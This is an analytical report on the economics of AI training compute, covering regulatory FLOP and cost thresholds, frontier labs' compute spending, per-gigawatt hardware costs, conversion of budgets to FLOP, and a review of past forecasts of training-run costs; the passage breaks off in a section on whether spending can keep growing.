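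Neither GPT-4 nor Gemini Ultra would have qualified. The AI Index puts Gemini Ultra's rental cost at $191 million, but Epoch AI estimates its training compute at only 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. Grok 4 exceeds both limits several times over.

New York's legislature passed a similar definition in June 2025 in the RAISE Act, again with thresholds of 10<sup>26</sup> operations and $100 million. The definition counted only the cost of the final training run, not of experiments, and used average published cloud prices in the United States, which are usually higher than the prices large customers negotiate.

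Whether a model near the threshold is covered can depend on which chip price is used. A training run of just over 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP on H100s, using 8-bit numbers at the 39.5% utilisation that Patel and Nishball report, would take about 35.5 million chip-hours. It would cost $83 million at the $2.35 market rate of early 2026, $120 million at the autumn median and $212 million at Amazon's reserved rate. On Blackwell chips running at the GB300's benchmark speed, the same run would take about 17 million chip-hours and cost less than $100 million at any price under $5.90 an hour.

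As computation gets cheaper, larger runs also fit under a fixed dollar limit, unless rising rental rates offset the gain. SB 1047 would have raised its limit with inflation, allowing even larger runs to fit under it. California's later law, SB 53 of September 2025, dropped the cost threshold. It keeps the threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations and reserves its strictest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which companies already have to calculate for their accounts. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December after agreeing with legislators on amendments that follow California's approach.

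## How much training compute can a lab's budget buy?

A gigawatt of GB200 GPUs running for 100 days can do roughly 4 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP. This costs the owner about $2.3 billion, or some $60 million for every 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. Anthropic spent more than four times that $2.3 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone. But labs use most of their chips to serve users and run experiments, so only a small part of the total budget goes to a final training run.

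### What the labs spend

The firmest figures come from Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives the company's costs for January to June. Epoch AI's Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts its third-quarter compute spending at nearly $10 billion, more than the previous two quarters combined. The other figures in the table come from press reports that Epoch AI collected, except OpenAI's 2026 plan, which comes from Epoch AI's account of testimony by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

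| Year | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $0.43 billion | – |
| 2024 | $2.5 billion | $6.8 billion |
| 2025 | $6.8 billion | $16.3 billion |
| 2026 | $8.9 billion (first half), nearly $10 billion (third quarter) | about $50 billion (planned) |

The press figures deserve some trust. In May 2026, the press reported that Anthropic's bill was doubling from about $3 billion in the first quarter to $6 billion in the second, and the filing later confirmed a total of almost exactly $9 billion.

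Some of the recent increase in spending reflects higher prices. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports an operating loss of $567 million on revenue of $17 billion. Anthropic blamed the loss mainly on computing capacity bought under short-term commitments, which "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under its multi-year deals. A lab that doubles its spending by adding short-term capacity gets less than twice the compute.

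A lab's budget can also far exceed its revenue. When Anthropic announced a $50 billion infrastructure plan in November 2025, its annualized revenue was less than $9 billion. According to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), investors have since lent nearly $50 billion for the buildout. Anthropic's spending commitments now total $895.4 billion, mostly for compute and infrastructure. That sum covers future years, so it is a poor guide to how many chips the company can use today.

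### What a gigawatt costs per year

To compare a lab's yearly bill with hardware that lasts several years, an analyst has to turn the purchase price into a yearly cost. Dividing the price by the years of use gives too low a figure, because the owner also needs a return on the money tied up in the equipment. The capital recovery factor (CRF) includes that return:

CRF = r / (1 − (1 + r)<sup>−n</sup>)

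Here r is the yearly return that lenders and shareholders require, and n is the life of the equipment in years. Multiplying the purchase price by the CRF gives the fixed yearly payment that repays it, with interest, over n years.

For example, investors committed to lend $34.5 billion to a company that buys racks of Google's TPUs and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Most of the debt pays 5.75% interest, and the riskiest part pays 8.5%. If the average rate is 6% and the lease repays everything in five equal yearly payments, each payment is 0.06 / (1 − 1.06<sup>−5</sup>) = 0.237 of the debt, or $8.2 billion. Dividing the debt by five would ignore interest and give $6.9 billion.

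Epoch AI's model of a one-gigawatt GB200 data center applies a CRF of 0.24 to the servers and network and 0.13 to the longer-lived facility. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* gives the totals, $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to operate. A split of about $24 billion for servers and network and $14 billion for the facility reproduces the model's yearly cost:

- servers and network: $24 billion × 0.24 = $5.8 billion
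- facility: $14 billion × 0.13 = $1.8 billion
- operation: $0.9 billion
- total: $8.5 billion a year

Electricity costs about $590 million a year, or 7% of the total. In the model, the equipment draws 71% of its rated power on average, cooling and other overhead add 14%, and a kilowatt-hour costs 8.34 cents. Doubling the price of electricity would raise the yearly cost less than shortening the life of the servers by a year.

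### How long does the equipment last?

Epoch AI's total rises from $8.5 billion to about $13 billion if the computing equipment lasts three years, and falls to about $7 billion if it lasts seven. The factor of 0.24 in the main estimate is consistent with a life of five years at a 6% return, or five and a half years at 9%.

Companies disagree about how long their servers will remain useful. From January 2025, Amazon cut the life it assumes for some of its servers from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development, while Meta raised its assumption to five and a half years. Later that year, the investor Michael Burry accused large technology companies of inflating their profits by assuming lifespans this long when Nvidia releases new products every two to three years.

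The argument for assuming that chips have a short useful life is that new chips improve quickly. A Vera Rubin rack does about twice as much 8-bit arithmetic per unit of power as a GB200 rack, so an owner whose site has no spare power might gain by replacing chips that still work. Rents can also fall sharply, as they did for the H100 between 2023 and late 2025.

Rental prices in 2026 suggest a longer useful life. Four years after the H100's release, the median on-demand rate was about $3.39 an hour, nearly three times the $1.17 an hour that SemiAnalysis estimates it costs to own one. Anthropic's contract with SpaceX, which includes many H100s, runs until May 2029, although either side can leave early. The TPU financing is weaker evidence for a longer life. Investors accepted a five-year lease, but Broadcom promised to cover most of the losses on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stops paying.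 Only $4.5 billion depends entirely on Anthropic's payments and the resale value of the racks.

On this evidence, a useful life of three years looks too short, at least for chips that the owner can rent out. But rents are high because chips are scarce, and a large increase in supply could quickly make old chips unprofitable. Five or six years is a reasonable central assumption, and the $13 billion figure shows the effect if it is wrong.

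### What labs pay per gigawatt

Epoch AI's $8.5 billion per gigawatt is the cost to a hyperscaler that owns the data center. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their capacity, so they also pay for the cloud company's profit. OpenAI's capacity grew from 0.6 gigawatts at the end of 2024 to 1.9 at the end of 2025, which averages about 1.13 gigawatts over the year if it grew at a constant percentage rate. Dividing OpenAI's $16.3 billion bill by that average gives a rough estimate of $14 billion per gigawatt, 1.7 times the owner's cost.

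Not all of that gap is profit. Many of OpenAI's chips were H100s, and Epoch AI estimated the owner's cost at $10.8 billion per gigawatt in an older model based on H100 servers. The bill may also include services other than chips. Still, $14 billion is believable, since renting a gigawatt of GB200s at SemiAnalysis's retail rate of $4.00 an hour would cost almost $17 billion a year.

At $14 billion per gigawatt, OpenAI's planned $50 billion would pay for an average of about 3.6 gigawatts in 2026. Some outside forecasters expect the company to reach 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of the year. If its capacity grew at a constant percentage rate from 1.9 to 5.5 gigawatts over the year, it would average 3.4 gigawatts, so the plan and the forecasts are consistent.

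Anthropic seems to have paid less per gigawatt than OpenAI. Its 2025 bill was 42% of OpenAI's, but OpenAI estimated in a memo to investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts of capacity at the end of the year, about 74% of OpenAI's. Epoch AI suggests several reasons for the difference. Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year, and it relies heavily on Trainium chips and TPUs, which are cheaper than Nvidia's GPUs. The memo could also be wrong, since OpenAI was estimating a competitor's capacity.

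### How labs divide their compute

A lab uses its chips to run finished models for users, conduct experiments, and train new models. Labs seldom say how much of their compute goes to each. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) concludes from reported figures that OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between research and development (R&D) and serving users. Epoch AI has dollar figures for three other companies.

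| Company | Period | R&D compute | Serving users | R&D share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2025 | – | – | about 50% |
| Anthropic | 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |
| MiniMax | January–September 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% |
| Z.ai | January–June 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% |

The two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, published their numbers in listing documents. Anthropic's numbers come from press reports near the end of the year, and its $2.7 billion cost of serving users is inferred from a reported gross margin of 40% on $4.5 billion of revenue. MiniMax and Z.ai had much less revenue, which explains why serving users took so little of their compute.

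R&D includes experiments as well as final training runs. Multiplying the R&D shares above by Denain and Wu's estimates of the fraction spent on final runs puts those runs at about 5% of all compute spending at OpenAI, 12% at Z.ai and 18% at MiniMax. The periods covered by the two sets of figures don't match exactly, and OpenAI's R&D share was higher in 2024 than in 2025, so its 5% could be a little low.

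Anthropic's 2025 split of compute spending between R&D and serving users can't still hold. That year, the company spent 60 cents on serving users for every dollar of revenue. At that ratio, serving users would have cost $10.2 billion in the third quarter of 2026, when revenue was $17 billion, which is more than the company's entire compute bill for the quarter. The cost of serving users must therefore have fallen substantially relative to revenue, through higher efficiency or higher prices. The size of the fall is unknown, so the current R&D share could be well above or below 60%.

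Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, examines how R&D compute is used. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports the results for the week of 13–20 July. Safety work took about 6% of R&D compute, and R&D driven by AI systems took about 12%. Neither figure shows how R&D compute is split between final training runs and experiments, or how total compute is split between research and serving users. That week may also have been unusual, especially if a large run started or finished in it.

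Anthropic warned against reading the 6% as a measure of effort, because safety research usually needs much less compute than training a frontier model (IT之家, *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*, 2026). It published such numbers because they could help to monitor a coordinated slowdown of AI development, and it considers compute "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process" (quoted in Wheatley, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, 2026).

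A fuller breakdown of a lab's compute would need more categories, including one for idle chips, such as spares, machines under repair and new racks that haven't started work. The lab pays for these too, so they belong in any calculation that starts from its spending. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, include this category in their proposal that labs log every job on their chips, publish the totals about every two weeks and let an outside auditor check them. In their invented example, 7% of compute is idle and 19% serves customers.

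Some work also fits more than one category. Dean and Larsen count generating text during reinforcement learning as internal use of a model, while a lab might count it as training. Customers' conversations can also become training data. Two labs with identical operations could therefore report different training shares.

### From dollars to FLOP

Dollars turn into FLOP through the power of a data center. Epoch AI assumes that a GB200 GPU needs 2,090 watts, including its share of the other computing equipment. For one gigawatt, 100 days, 16-bit numbers and 35% utilisation:

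- 1 billion watts / 2,090 watts = 478,000 GPUs
- 478,000 × 2.5 × 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s × 35% = 4.2 × 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP/s
- 4.2 × 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP/s × 8.64 million seconds = 3.6 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP
- $8.5 billion × 100 / 365 = $2.3 billion

Each 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP then costs $64 million. If we count only the 1,833 watts that each GPU and its share of the server draw, a gigawatt can power 546,000 GPUs. Training compute is then 4.1 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, at $56 million per 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. Both costs round to $60 million.

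The price assumption is reasonable. For 478,000 GPUs over a full year, $8.5 billion works out to $2.03 per GPU-hour, slightly more than SemiAnalysis's figure of $1.86 for owning the same chip. Utilisation is less certain. Meta achieved 41% on 16,000 H100s, and Epoch AI considers 30% to 50% typical, but a run on 478,000 GPUs would be about thirty times larger than Meta's. Larger clusters lose more time to communication and breakdowns, so 35% is a sensible guess, though there is little direct evidence for it.

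In the earlier example, a run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP on H100s at $2 per GPU-hour cost $140 million, more than twice the $64 million here. The newer chip does more arithmetic per dollar, and the $64 million doesn't include a cloud company's profit. At the $14 billion per gigawatt that OpenAI seems to have paid, the same computation on GB200s would cost about $106 million.

Suppose a lab spends $10 billion, roughly Anthropic's bill for one quarter, and devotes 10% of it to one final run. At $64 million per 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, that buys 1.6 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP. The table changes one input at a time to show which matters most.

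| Input | Range | FLOP for the final run | Highest divided by lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly cost of a gigawatt | $14 billion to $7 billion | 0.9–1.9 × 10<sup>27</sup> | 2.0 |
| Utilisation | 30% to 50% | 1.3–2.2 × 10<sup>27</sup> | 1.7 |
| Number format | 16-bit to 8-bit | 1.6–3.1 × 10<sup>27</sup> | 2.0 |
| Share for the final run | 5% to 18% | 0.8–2.8 × 10<sup>27</sup> | 3.6 |

The share of a lab's chips given to one training run matters most, even though its range covers only the three companies with estimates. It is also the input a lab can change most freely. Price, utilisation and number format depend on the market and on engineering, but managers could decide next month to give half of all chips to one run.

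The number format probably matters less than the table suggests. In Patel and Nishball's H100 benchmarks, switching to 8-bit numbers made training about 1.5 times as fast. Utilisation could matter more. If half of the operations were for reinforcement learning and ran at 10% utilisation, the run would get 0.7 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP instead of 1.6 × 10<sup>27</sup>. A lab in a hurry can also face prices above the range. At the $50 billion per gigawatt that SemiAnalysis reports for some capacity available at short notice, the same money would buy about a sixth as much.

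Errors in several inputs multiply. The least favourable value in every row gives a training run of 4 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, while the most favourable gives almost 10<sup>28</sup>, or 24 times as much. Even an outsider who knows exactly how much a lab spends can't estimate the compute used for its largest model to within a factor of ten.

### Why affordable compute is only a ceiling

Anthropic's spending in the third quarter was equivalent to close to $40 billion a year. At $14 billion per gigawatt, that would pay for about 2.9 gigawatts and, if all the chips were GB200s, nearly 4 × 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP in a year. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 each took less than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, according to Anthropic. That ceiling is hundreds of times the compute used for each of those models.

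Part of the gap is physical. A lab's chips sit in many places, and training one model across distant sites is difficult. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic had access to 1.19 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and that Trainium2 chips on Amazon's campus in Indiana provided about 470,000 of them. In 100 days at 35% utilisation with 16-bit numbers, the whole fleet could do about 3.6 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, but the Indiana campus could do only 1.4 × 10<sup>27</sup>. New capacity also arrives gradually. The lenders financing Anthropic's TPU racks expect to release their money in about 16 stages over more than a year.

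The rest depends on how the lab chooses to use its chips. Serving users brings in revenue, and experiments may lead to a better way to train the next model. A lab may gain more from these uses than from making its largest run larger, and outsiders can't tell from its spending which it chose.

The ceiling can also be too low, because it depends on an assumed price and some labs pay less for computing capacity. If Anthropic really had 74% of OpenAI's capacity for 42% of the cost, an estimate of its compute based on OpenAI's price per gigawatt would be too low by a factor of almost 1.8. A lab inside a larger company, such as Google DeepMind, may also use chips that aren't counted in its own spending.

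A lab's budget puts a ceiling on its training compute, which can rule out some claims. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023, when an H100 on a one-year contract cost about $3 an hour. At 40% utilisation with 16-bit numbers, the entire budget would have bought about 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. Even with 8-bit training at the same utilisation and a discount of a third, it would have bought only about 6 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, so a claim that the company trained a 10<sup>27</sup>-FLOP model that year must be wrong.

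## How do hardware costs enter forecasts of larger training runs?

Forecasters use hardware prices to turn a budget into an amount of training compute. Most of them rely on one relation:

growth in training compute = growth in spending per run × growth in FLOP per dollar

If a lab doubles its spending on its largest run every year and each dollar buys 1.4 times as much computation as the year before, training compute grows by a factor of 2.8 a year. After five years it has grown by a factor of 172, of which 32 comes from spending and 5.4 from better hardware, multiplied together.

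This version works when spending means the cost of the chip-hours a run uses, whether amortized or rented. Acquisition cost needs more factors, because a lab can run the same cluster for longer without buying anything:

growth in training compute = growth in acquisition cost × growth in peak FLOP/s per dollar × growth in run length × growth in utilisation

### Testing the relation on past growth

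Cottier and colleagues found that amortized cost grew by a factor of 2.4 a year, and price-performance grew by about 1.4. Multiplied together, these rates imply that training compute grew by a factor of 3.4 a year, but measured growth was faster, at 4 to 5. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* cites an estimate of 4.2 for the largest models between 2018 and 2024, with a 90% interval of 3.6 to 4.9. Over five years, the difference between 3.4 and 4.2 compounds to almost a factor of three.

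Longer training runs can explain the gap only in the second version of the relation, which uses acquisition cost. Amortized cost already includes run length, because a longer run uses more chip-hours. The ten largest runs lengthened by a factor of 1.4 a year between 2019 and 2025. With the growth of 2.5 a year that Cottier and colleagues found for acquisition cost, the second version gives 2.5 × 1.4 × 1.4 = 4.9.

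Number formats explain part of the gap. The price-performance trend, a factor of 1.4 a year, is for 32-bit arithmetic, but labs moved to 16-bit and then partly to 8-bit numbers. The peak performance of the leading company-owned supercomputers grew by a factor of 2.7 a year with 16-bit numbers and 3.0 in the fastest format each machine offered. Changing formats therefore added about 11% a year, which would raise the product from 3.4 to 3.7.

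The rest of the gap could be measurement error. The upper end of the interval for cost growth, 2.9, would give a product of 4.1, and leaving out models trained on TPUs would give 4.2. Estimates of compute growth have also changed. *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation* (Scharre, 2024) used Epoch AI's 2023 estimate that training compute for the largest models doubled every 7.0 months, or grew by a factor of 3.3 a year, which would leave no gap.

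In two other rough comparisons, computing capacity grew faster than spending. Epoch AI estimates that the AI computing capacity installed worldwide in 2025 was 2.7 times the amount installed in 2024, while hyperscalers' capital expenditure rose by 70%. OpenAI's compute spending grew by a factor of 2.4 in 2025, while its computing power roughly quadrupled.

| Case | Spending growth | Growth in computation per dollar | Product | Measured compute growth |
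|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest training runs | 2.4 | 1.4 | 3.4 | 4–5 |
| The same, without TPU costs | 3.0 | 1.4 | 4.2 | 4–5 |
| New AI capacity worldwide, 2025 | 1.7 | 1.49 | 2.5 | 2.7 |
| OpenAI, 2025 | 2.4 | 1.49 | 3.6 | about 4 |

The last two products are slightly low, probably because 1.49 is a three-year average and the switch to Blackwell made 2025 better than average. Capital expenditure also covers buildings and equipment unrelated to AI.

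Many forecasters calculate growth in spending by dividing growth in training compute by growth in price-performance, instead of measuring it. Scharre did this, and so did Epoch AI in a 2025 forecast discussed below. The three numbers then agree automatically, so their agreement is no evidence that any of them is right.

### Forecasts from 2018 to 2024

In 2018, Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI published "AI and Compute", which found that the compute used in the largest training runs had grown 300,000-fold since 2012. It had doubled every 3.4 months, or grown more than 11-fold a year. They thought cost would eventually limit this growth but expected it to continue in the short term.

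In a reply the same year, the researcher Ryan Carey considered how long anyone could pay for such growth in training compute. He started from an estimated $10 million for the largest run of 2018 and assumed that the price of computation would fall tenfold every 4 to 12 years. According to Scharre's summary, the cost of the largest run would still have to rise tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years to sustain that growth. It would reach $20 billion, which Carey took as the most a private company could spend, in 2021 or 2022, and a government's limit of $200 billion about two years later. Making computation a further thousand times cheaper would delay these dates by only three or four years.

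Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser made a similar forecast of the cost of the largest training runs in 2022. They assumed that computation per dollar would double every two to four years and projected that the largest run would cost more than the US economy produces in a year by June 2026, or by May 2027 at the latest. They also doubted that labs could get enough chips or make such large clusters work, and suspected that growth was already slowing.

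These calculations were meant to show that the trend had to break, and it did. GPT-4's training run in 2022 cost about $40 million, compared with $20 billion on Carey's path. The most expensive run with a public estimate by July 2026, Grok 4's, cost about $500 million. Carey's range for hardware prices was sound. It corresponds to computation per dollar growing by a factor of 1.2 to 1.8 a year, and the measured rates are about 1.4 to 1.5. Carey's limit on corporate spending now looks low. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) counts over $210 billion of capital expenditure by Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta in a single quarter. However, that money paid for fleets of data centers, and no known training run has cost $20 billion.

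In a 2020 report on "biological anchors", Ajeya Cotra estimated when someone could afford to train an AI system capable of transforming the economy. She estimated the compute such a system might need by comparison with quantities from biology, such as the computation done by a human brain. To find when this would become affordable, she combined projections of hardware prices and willingness to spend. She assumed that computation per dollar would double about every two and a half years. She also assumed that spending on the largest training run would reach $300 million to $1 billion by 2025, then double roughly every two years to hundreds of billions of dollars by about 2040, and eventually level off at around 1% of the GDP of a large country.

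Cotra's range for 2025 was accurate, with Grok 4's cost of $500 million near the middle. For later years, Cotra assumed that costs would double every two years, or grow by a factor of 1.4 a year, which is slower than the measured trends of 2.4 to 3.5. If costs grew by a factor of 2.4 a year from Grok 4's, a run would reach $200 billion around 2032, about eight years earlier than on Cotra's curve. Hardware has also improved a little faster than Cotra assumed.

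Scharre, of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, started the forecast from GPT-4, with a training cost of $50 million and training compute of 2.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. With computation per dollar doubling every 2.1 years, the training cost had to double every 9.7 months to sustain the growth in training compute.

| Year | Cost of the largest run (2022 dollars) | Training compute |
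|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $280 million | 2.3 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP |
| 2027 | $3.6 billion | 8.0 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP |
| 2030 | $50 billion | 2.8 × 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP |
| 2033 | $600 billion | 1.0 × 10<sup>31</sup> FLOP |

Scharre judged that large companies could spend tens of billions of dollars a year on training if the payoff justified it. Meta, for example, had spent $36 billion on metaverse research in four years, with no guaranteed return. Companies would probably slow down before reaching that limit, so Scharre added a second projection in which the doubling time for cost lengthens by 1.5 months every year, a rate of slowing he calls arbitrary. In this projection, a training run costs $1 billion by 2027, $10 billion by 2033 and $100 billion by 2041.

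For 2025, the two paths imply costs of about $655 million and $360 million, and Grok 4's cost fell between them. The hardware assumption has been fairly accurate for companies that own their chips, but labs that rent pay more. Scharre's figures imply a cost of $64 million for 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in 2026, the same as the owner's cost calculated earlier for GB200s.

Scharre also points out that an error in the starting cost matters much less than an error in the growth rate, which compounds. If GPT-4 cost twice as much as assumed, every later cost would double. But across Scharre's 95% interval for the doubling time of cost, 7.3 to 13.5 months, the largest run of 2027 could cost anywhere from $1.1 billion to $15 billion.

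### Forecasts of how many models will pass a threshold

Some laws apply only to models trained with more than a fixed amount of compute. Two forecasts in spring 2025 estimated how many models these laws will cover.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) first projects the largest run of each year from three inputs:

- acquisition cost of the cluster, starting at about $3 billion at the beginning of 2025 and growing by a factor of about 3 a year
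- computation per dollar, growing by a factor of 1.3 a year
- run length, starting at 100 days and growing by about 13% a year

The product is 4.4, close to the historical growth factor of 4.6 that Epoch AI wanted to extend. Epoch AI then assumes that the training compute of other models is distributed below that of the largest model as in past years, and counts how many models exceed a threshold. In the median scenario, about 30 notable models exceed 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP by the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030.

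Two other scenarios assume different spending and numbers of developers. In the conservative scenario, the largest cluster costs $30 billion in 2030 and 61 models pass the threshold. In the aggressive one, it costs $1 trillion and 528 models pass. The median scenario uses $200 billion, which Epoch AI lowered from about $300 billion because training all the projected models would have needed too much electricity. Going from $3 billion to $200 billion in five years requires growth by a factor of only 2.3 a year, so the median scenario already includes a slowdown from the stated factor of 3.

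Epoch AI tested the method by predicting 2024 model counts from data up to 2022. The predictions were off by five models on average, and by 8.5 when the data stopped in 2019. But the test extrapolated training compute directly, so it did not check the assumptions about spending and hardware prices.

Vera Rubin provides a first check on the hardware assumption. Epoch AI expected speed per chip to grow by a factor of about 1.4 a year and the price, including the server and network, by 1.0 to 1.2. It started from an H100 at $24,000 to $48,000 in July 2023, ten months after the chip's release, to allow for the delay before published models used it. The same delay would date Vera Rubin to mid-2027. Its 16-bit speed then implies growth of 1.4 a year, as forecast, but its price of $6 million to $9.1 million per rack implies price growth of about 1.3 to 1.4 a year. Computation per dollar has therefore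 grown by only 1.0 to 1.1 a year with 16-bit numbers, and by about 1.2 to 1.4 with 8-bit numbers. The forecast of 1.3 for computation per dollar is still reasonable for labs that train with 8-bit numbers.

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, based their forecast on the number of chips rather than on prices. They took from an earlier forecast that the number of AI chips in the world would grow by a factor of 1.35 a year and the performance of each by 1.65, so the total stock of compute would grow by about 2.25. The share of that stock that companies use for AI would also grow by a factor of 1.5 a year, so the compute used would grow by 3.4. Historical data on training suggested 6.3, and they averaged the two figures, giving the 3.4 three times as much weight, to arrive at 4.1.

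"Trends in Frontier AI Model Count: A Forecast to 2028" forecasts that 45 to 148 models will exceed 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP by the end of 2028, with a median of 81. Chip supply has since grown faster than the paper assumed: Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. But the share of compute used for training may be lower than assumed, which would mean fewer or smaller models for a given total. The paper assigned 40% of AI compute in 2025 and 2026 to training models for release, whereas final runs took roughly 5% to 18% of compute spending at the three companies with estimates.

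For each forecast that used prices, the next table shows the assumptions as yearly growth rates. The spending rates for Lohn and Musser follow from their other inputs.

| Forecast | Growth in spending on the largest run | Growth in computation per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| Carey, 2018 | 5–8 | 1.2–1.8 |
| Cotra, 2020 | 1.4 after 2025 | 1.3 |
| Lohn and Musser, 2022 | 8–10 | 1.2–1.4 |
| Scharre, 2024 | 2.4, slower in the second path | 1.4 |
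| Epoch AI, 2025 | about 3, or 2.3 to reach $200 billion | 1.3 |
| Measured | 2.4–3.5 | 1.4–1.5 |

Forecasters have mostly been right about hardware but have disagreed widely about spending. In Epoch AI's scenarios, the cost of the largest cluster in 2030 varies by a factor of 33. By comparison, if computation per dollar grew by a factor of 1.5 a year instead of 1.3, total computation after five years would only double.

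### The machines behind the runs

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) covers AI clusters whether or not anyone trained a known model on them. Its researchers searched the web for AI supercomputers in successive 12-day periods from 2019 to early 2025, used a language model to extract names and chip counts, and checked the results by hand. They kept about 500 systems with at least 1% of the performance of the largest machine of their time. To measure growth at the frontier, they used the 57 systems that ranked among the world's ten fastest when they began operating.

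| Measure | Growth per year | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit performance | 2.5 | 2.4–2.7 |
| Number of chips | 1.6 | 1.5–1.8 |
| Performance per chip | 1.6 | 1.5–1.7 |
| Hardware cost, after inflation | 1.9 | 1.8–2.1 |
| Power | 2.0 | 1.6–2.2 |

Performance grew by a factor of 2.5 a year and cost by a factor of 1.9, so performance per dollar grew by a factor of about 1.3 a year. The data cover only 10% to 20% of the world's AI computing capacity and about half of the systems used for the 25 largest training runs.

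Hardware cost grew by a factor of 1.9 a year, more slowly than the cost of training runs, which grew by 2.4. The researchers attribute the difference to longer runs and rising staff costs. Staff costs can't explain it, because the 2.4 covers only hardware and energy. Longer runs can't explain why Cottier and colleagues found that acquisition cost grew by a factor of 2.5 a year, since that cost doesn't depend on how long a run lasts. The choice of machines is a better explanation, because the ten fastest systems include government supercomputers, whose performance grew by a factor of only 1.9 a year, compared with 2.7 for those owned by companies.

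Extending the trends from xAI's Colossus, the largest system in March 2025, gives the following projection:

| | Colossus, March 2025 | June 2026 | June 2028 | June 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit FLOP/s | 2 × 10<sup>20</sup> | 5 × 10<sup>20</sup> | 3 × 10<sup>21</sup> | 2 × 10<sup>22</sup> |
| Chips | 200,000 | 300,000 | 800,000 | 2 million |
| Hardware cost | $7 billion | $14 billion | $50 billion | $200 billion |
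| Power | 300 megawatts | 600 megawatts | 2 gigawatts | 9 gigawatts |

The researchers thought labs could get the chips and the money. They expected power to be the main constraint, since the run would need 9 gigawatts, which is about the output of nine nuclear reactors and more than any existing industrial site uses. Labs might therefore have to spread a run over several sites.

Growth since then has been faster than projected. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for computing capacity in one data center has grown 3.3-fold a year since August 2024, doubling every seven months. The record for power has grown 2.3-fold a year, doubling every ten months. If power kept growing at that rate from Colossus's 300 megawatts, a 9-gigawatt site would arrive about a year earlier than projected.

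Such a site would also cost more than projected. The projection implies $100,000 per chip in 2030, including the chip's share of the server and network. Vera Rubin already costs between $83,000 and $126,000 per GPU, based on a price of $6 million to $9.1 million per rack. The projected total is $290 billion, including $90 billion for the buildings and power equipment. At Bernstein's figure of $47 billion per gigawatt for Vera Rubin, 9 gigawatts would cost $423 billion.

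Labs can't keep increasing training compute by making runs longer. If run length kept growing by a factor of 1.4 a year, the largest runs in 2030 would last 16 months. Epoch AI estimates that a lab seeking the best performance for its money should train for at most nine months, because a lab that starts later can use better hardware. Once runs stop getting longer, hardware spending has to grow faster to keep compute growing at the same rate. If price-performance improves by a factor of 1.4 a year, training compute can grow by a factor of 4.5 a year with spending on clusters growing by a factor of 2.3, as long as runs keep lengthening at their current rate. If run length is fixed, spending has to grow by a factor of 3.2 a year.

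### The billion-dollar run

In 2024, Cottier and colleagues extrapolated their trend and concluded that the largest training runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027. One billion dollars is 25 times GPT-4's $40 million, an increase that takes 3.7 years if costs grow 2.4 times a year. Grok 4 already cost half a billion dollars in mid-2025, and at the same growth rate the largest runs would reach $1 billion about ten months later.

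They also cited a faster timetable from Amodei, by then chief executive of Anthropic, in which a single training run would cost close to $1 billion in 2024 and up to $10 billion within the following two years.

Whether Amodei was right depends on how cost is measured. The hardware for GPT-4 would have cost about $800 million to buy, and the hardware for Grok 4 between $3 billion and $6 billion, so a training run on a billion-dollar cluster has already happened. But no public estimate of a run's amortized or rental cost has reached $1 billion. By that measure, Amodei's date of 2024 was too early, unless a lab made a larger run that outsiders don't know about.

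By late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI could afford a billion-dollar training run. It would cost about a tenth of Anthropic's compute bill for the third quarter, or 2% of the $50 billion that OpenAI planned to spend on compute that year. If OpenAI still spent about 5% of its compute budget on final training runs, it would have $2.5 billion for all of them. A $10 billion run would be harder to afford, since it would cost about as much as Anthropic's entire third-quarter compute bill.

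At the GB200 costs calculated earlier, $1 billion buys 0.9–1.6 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP. That is at least nine times the compute used to train most of the Claude models released in 2026. A lab that can afford a billion-dollar run may decide against it, and extrapolating from past costs doesn't account for that possibility.

### Can spending keep growing?

One argument for a slowdown is that capital expenditure at the companies that build the data centers is growing faster than their operating cash flow, which is the cash a business generates before it invests any. Epoch AI found that from 2023 to early 2026, capital expenditure at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle grew by 70% a year and operating cash flow by 23%. If those trends continued, capital expenditure would overtake operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026.

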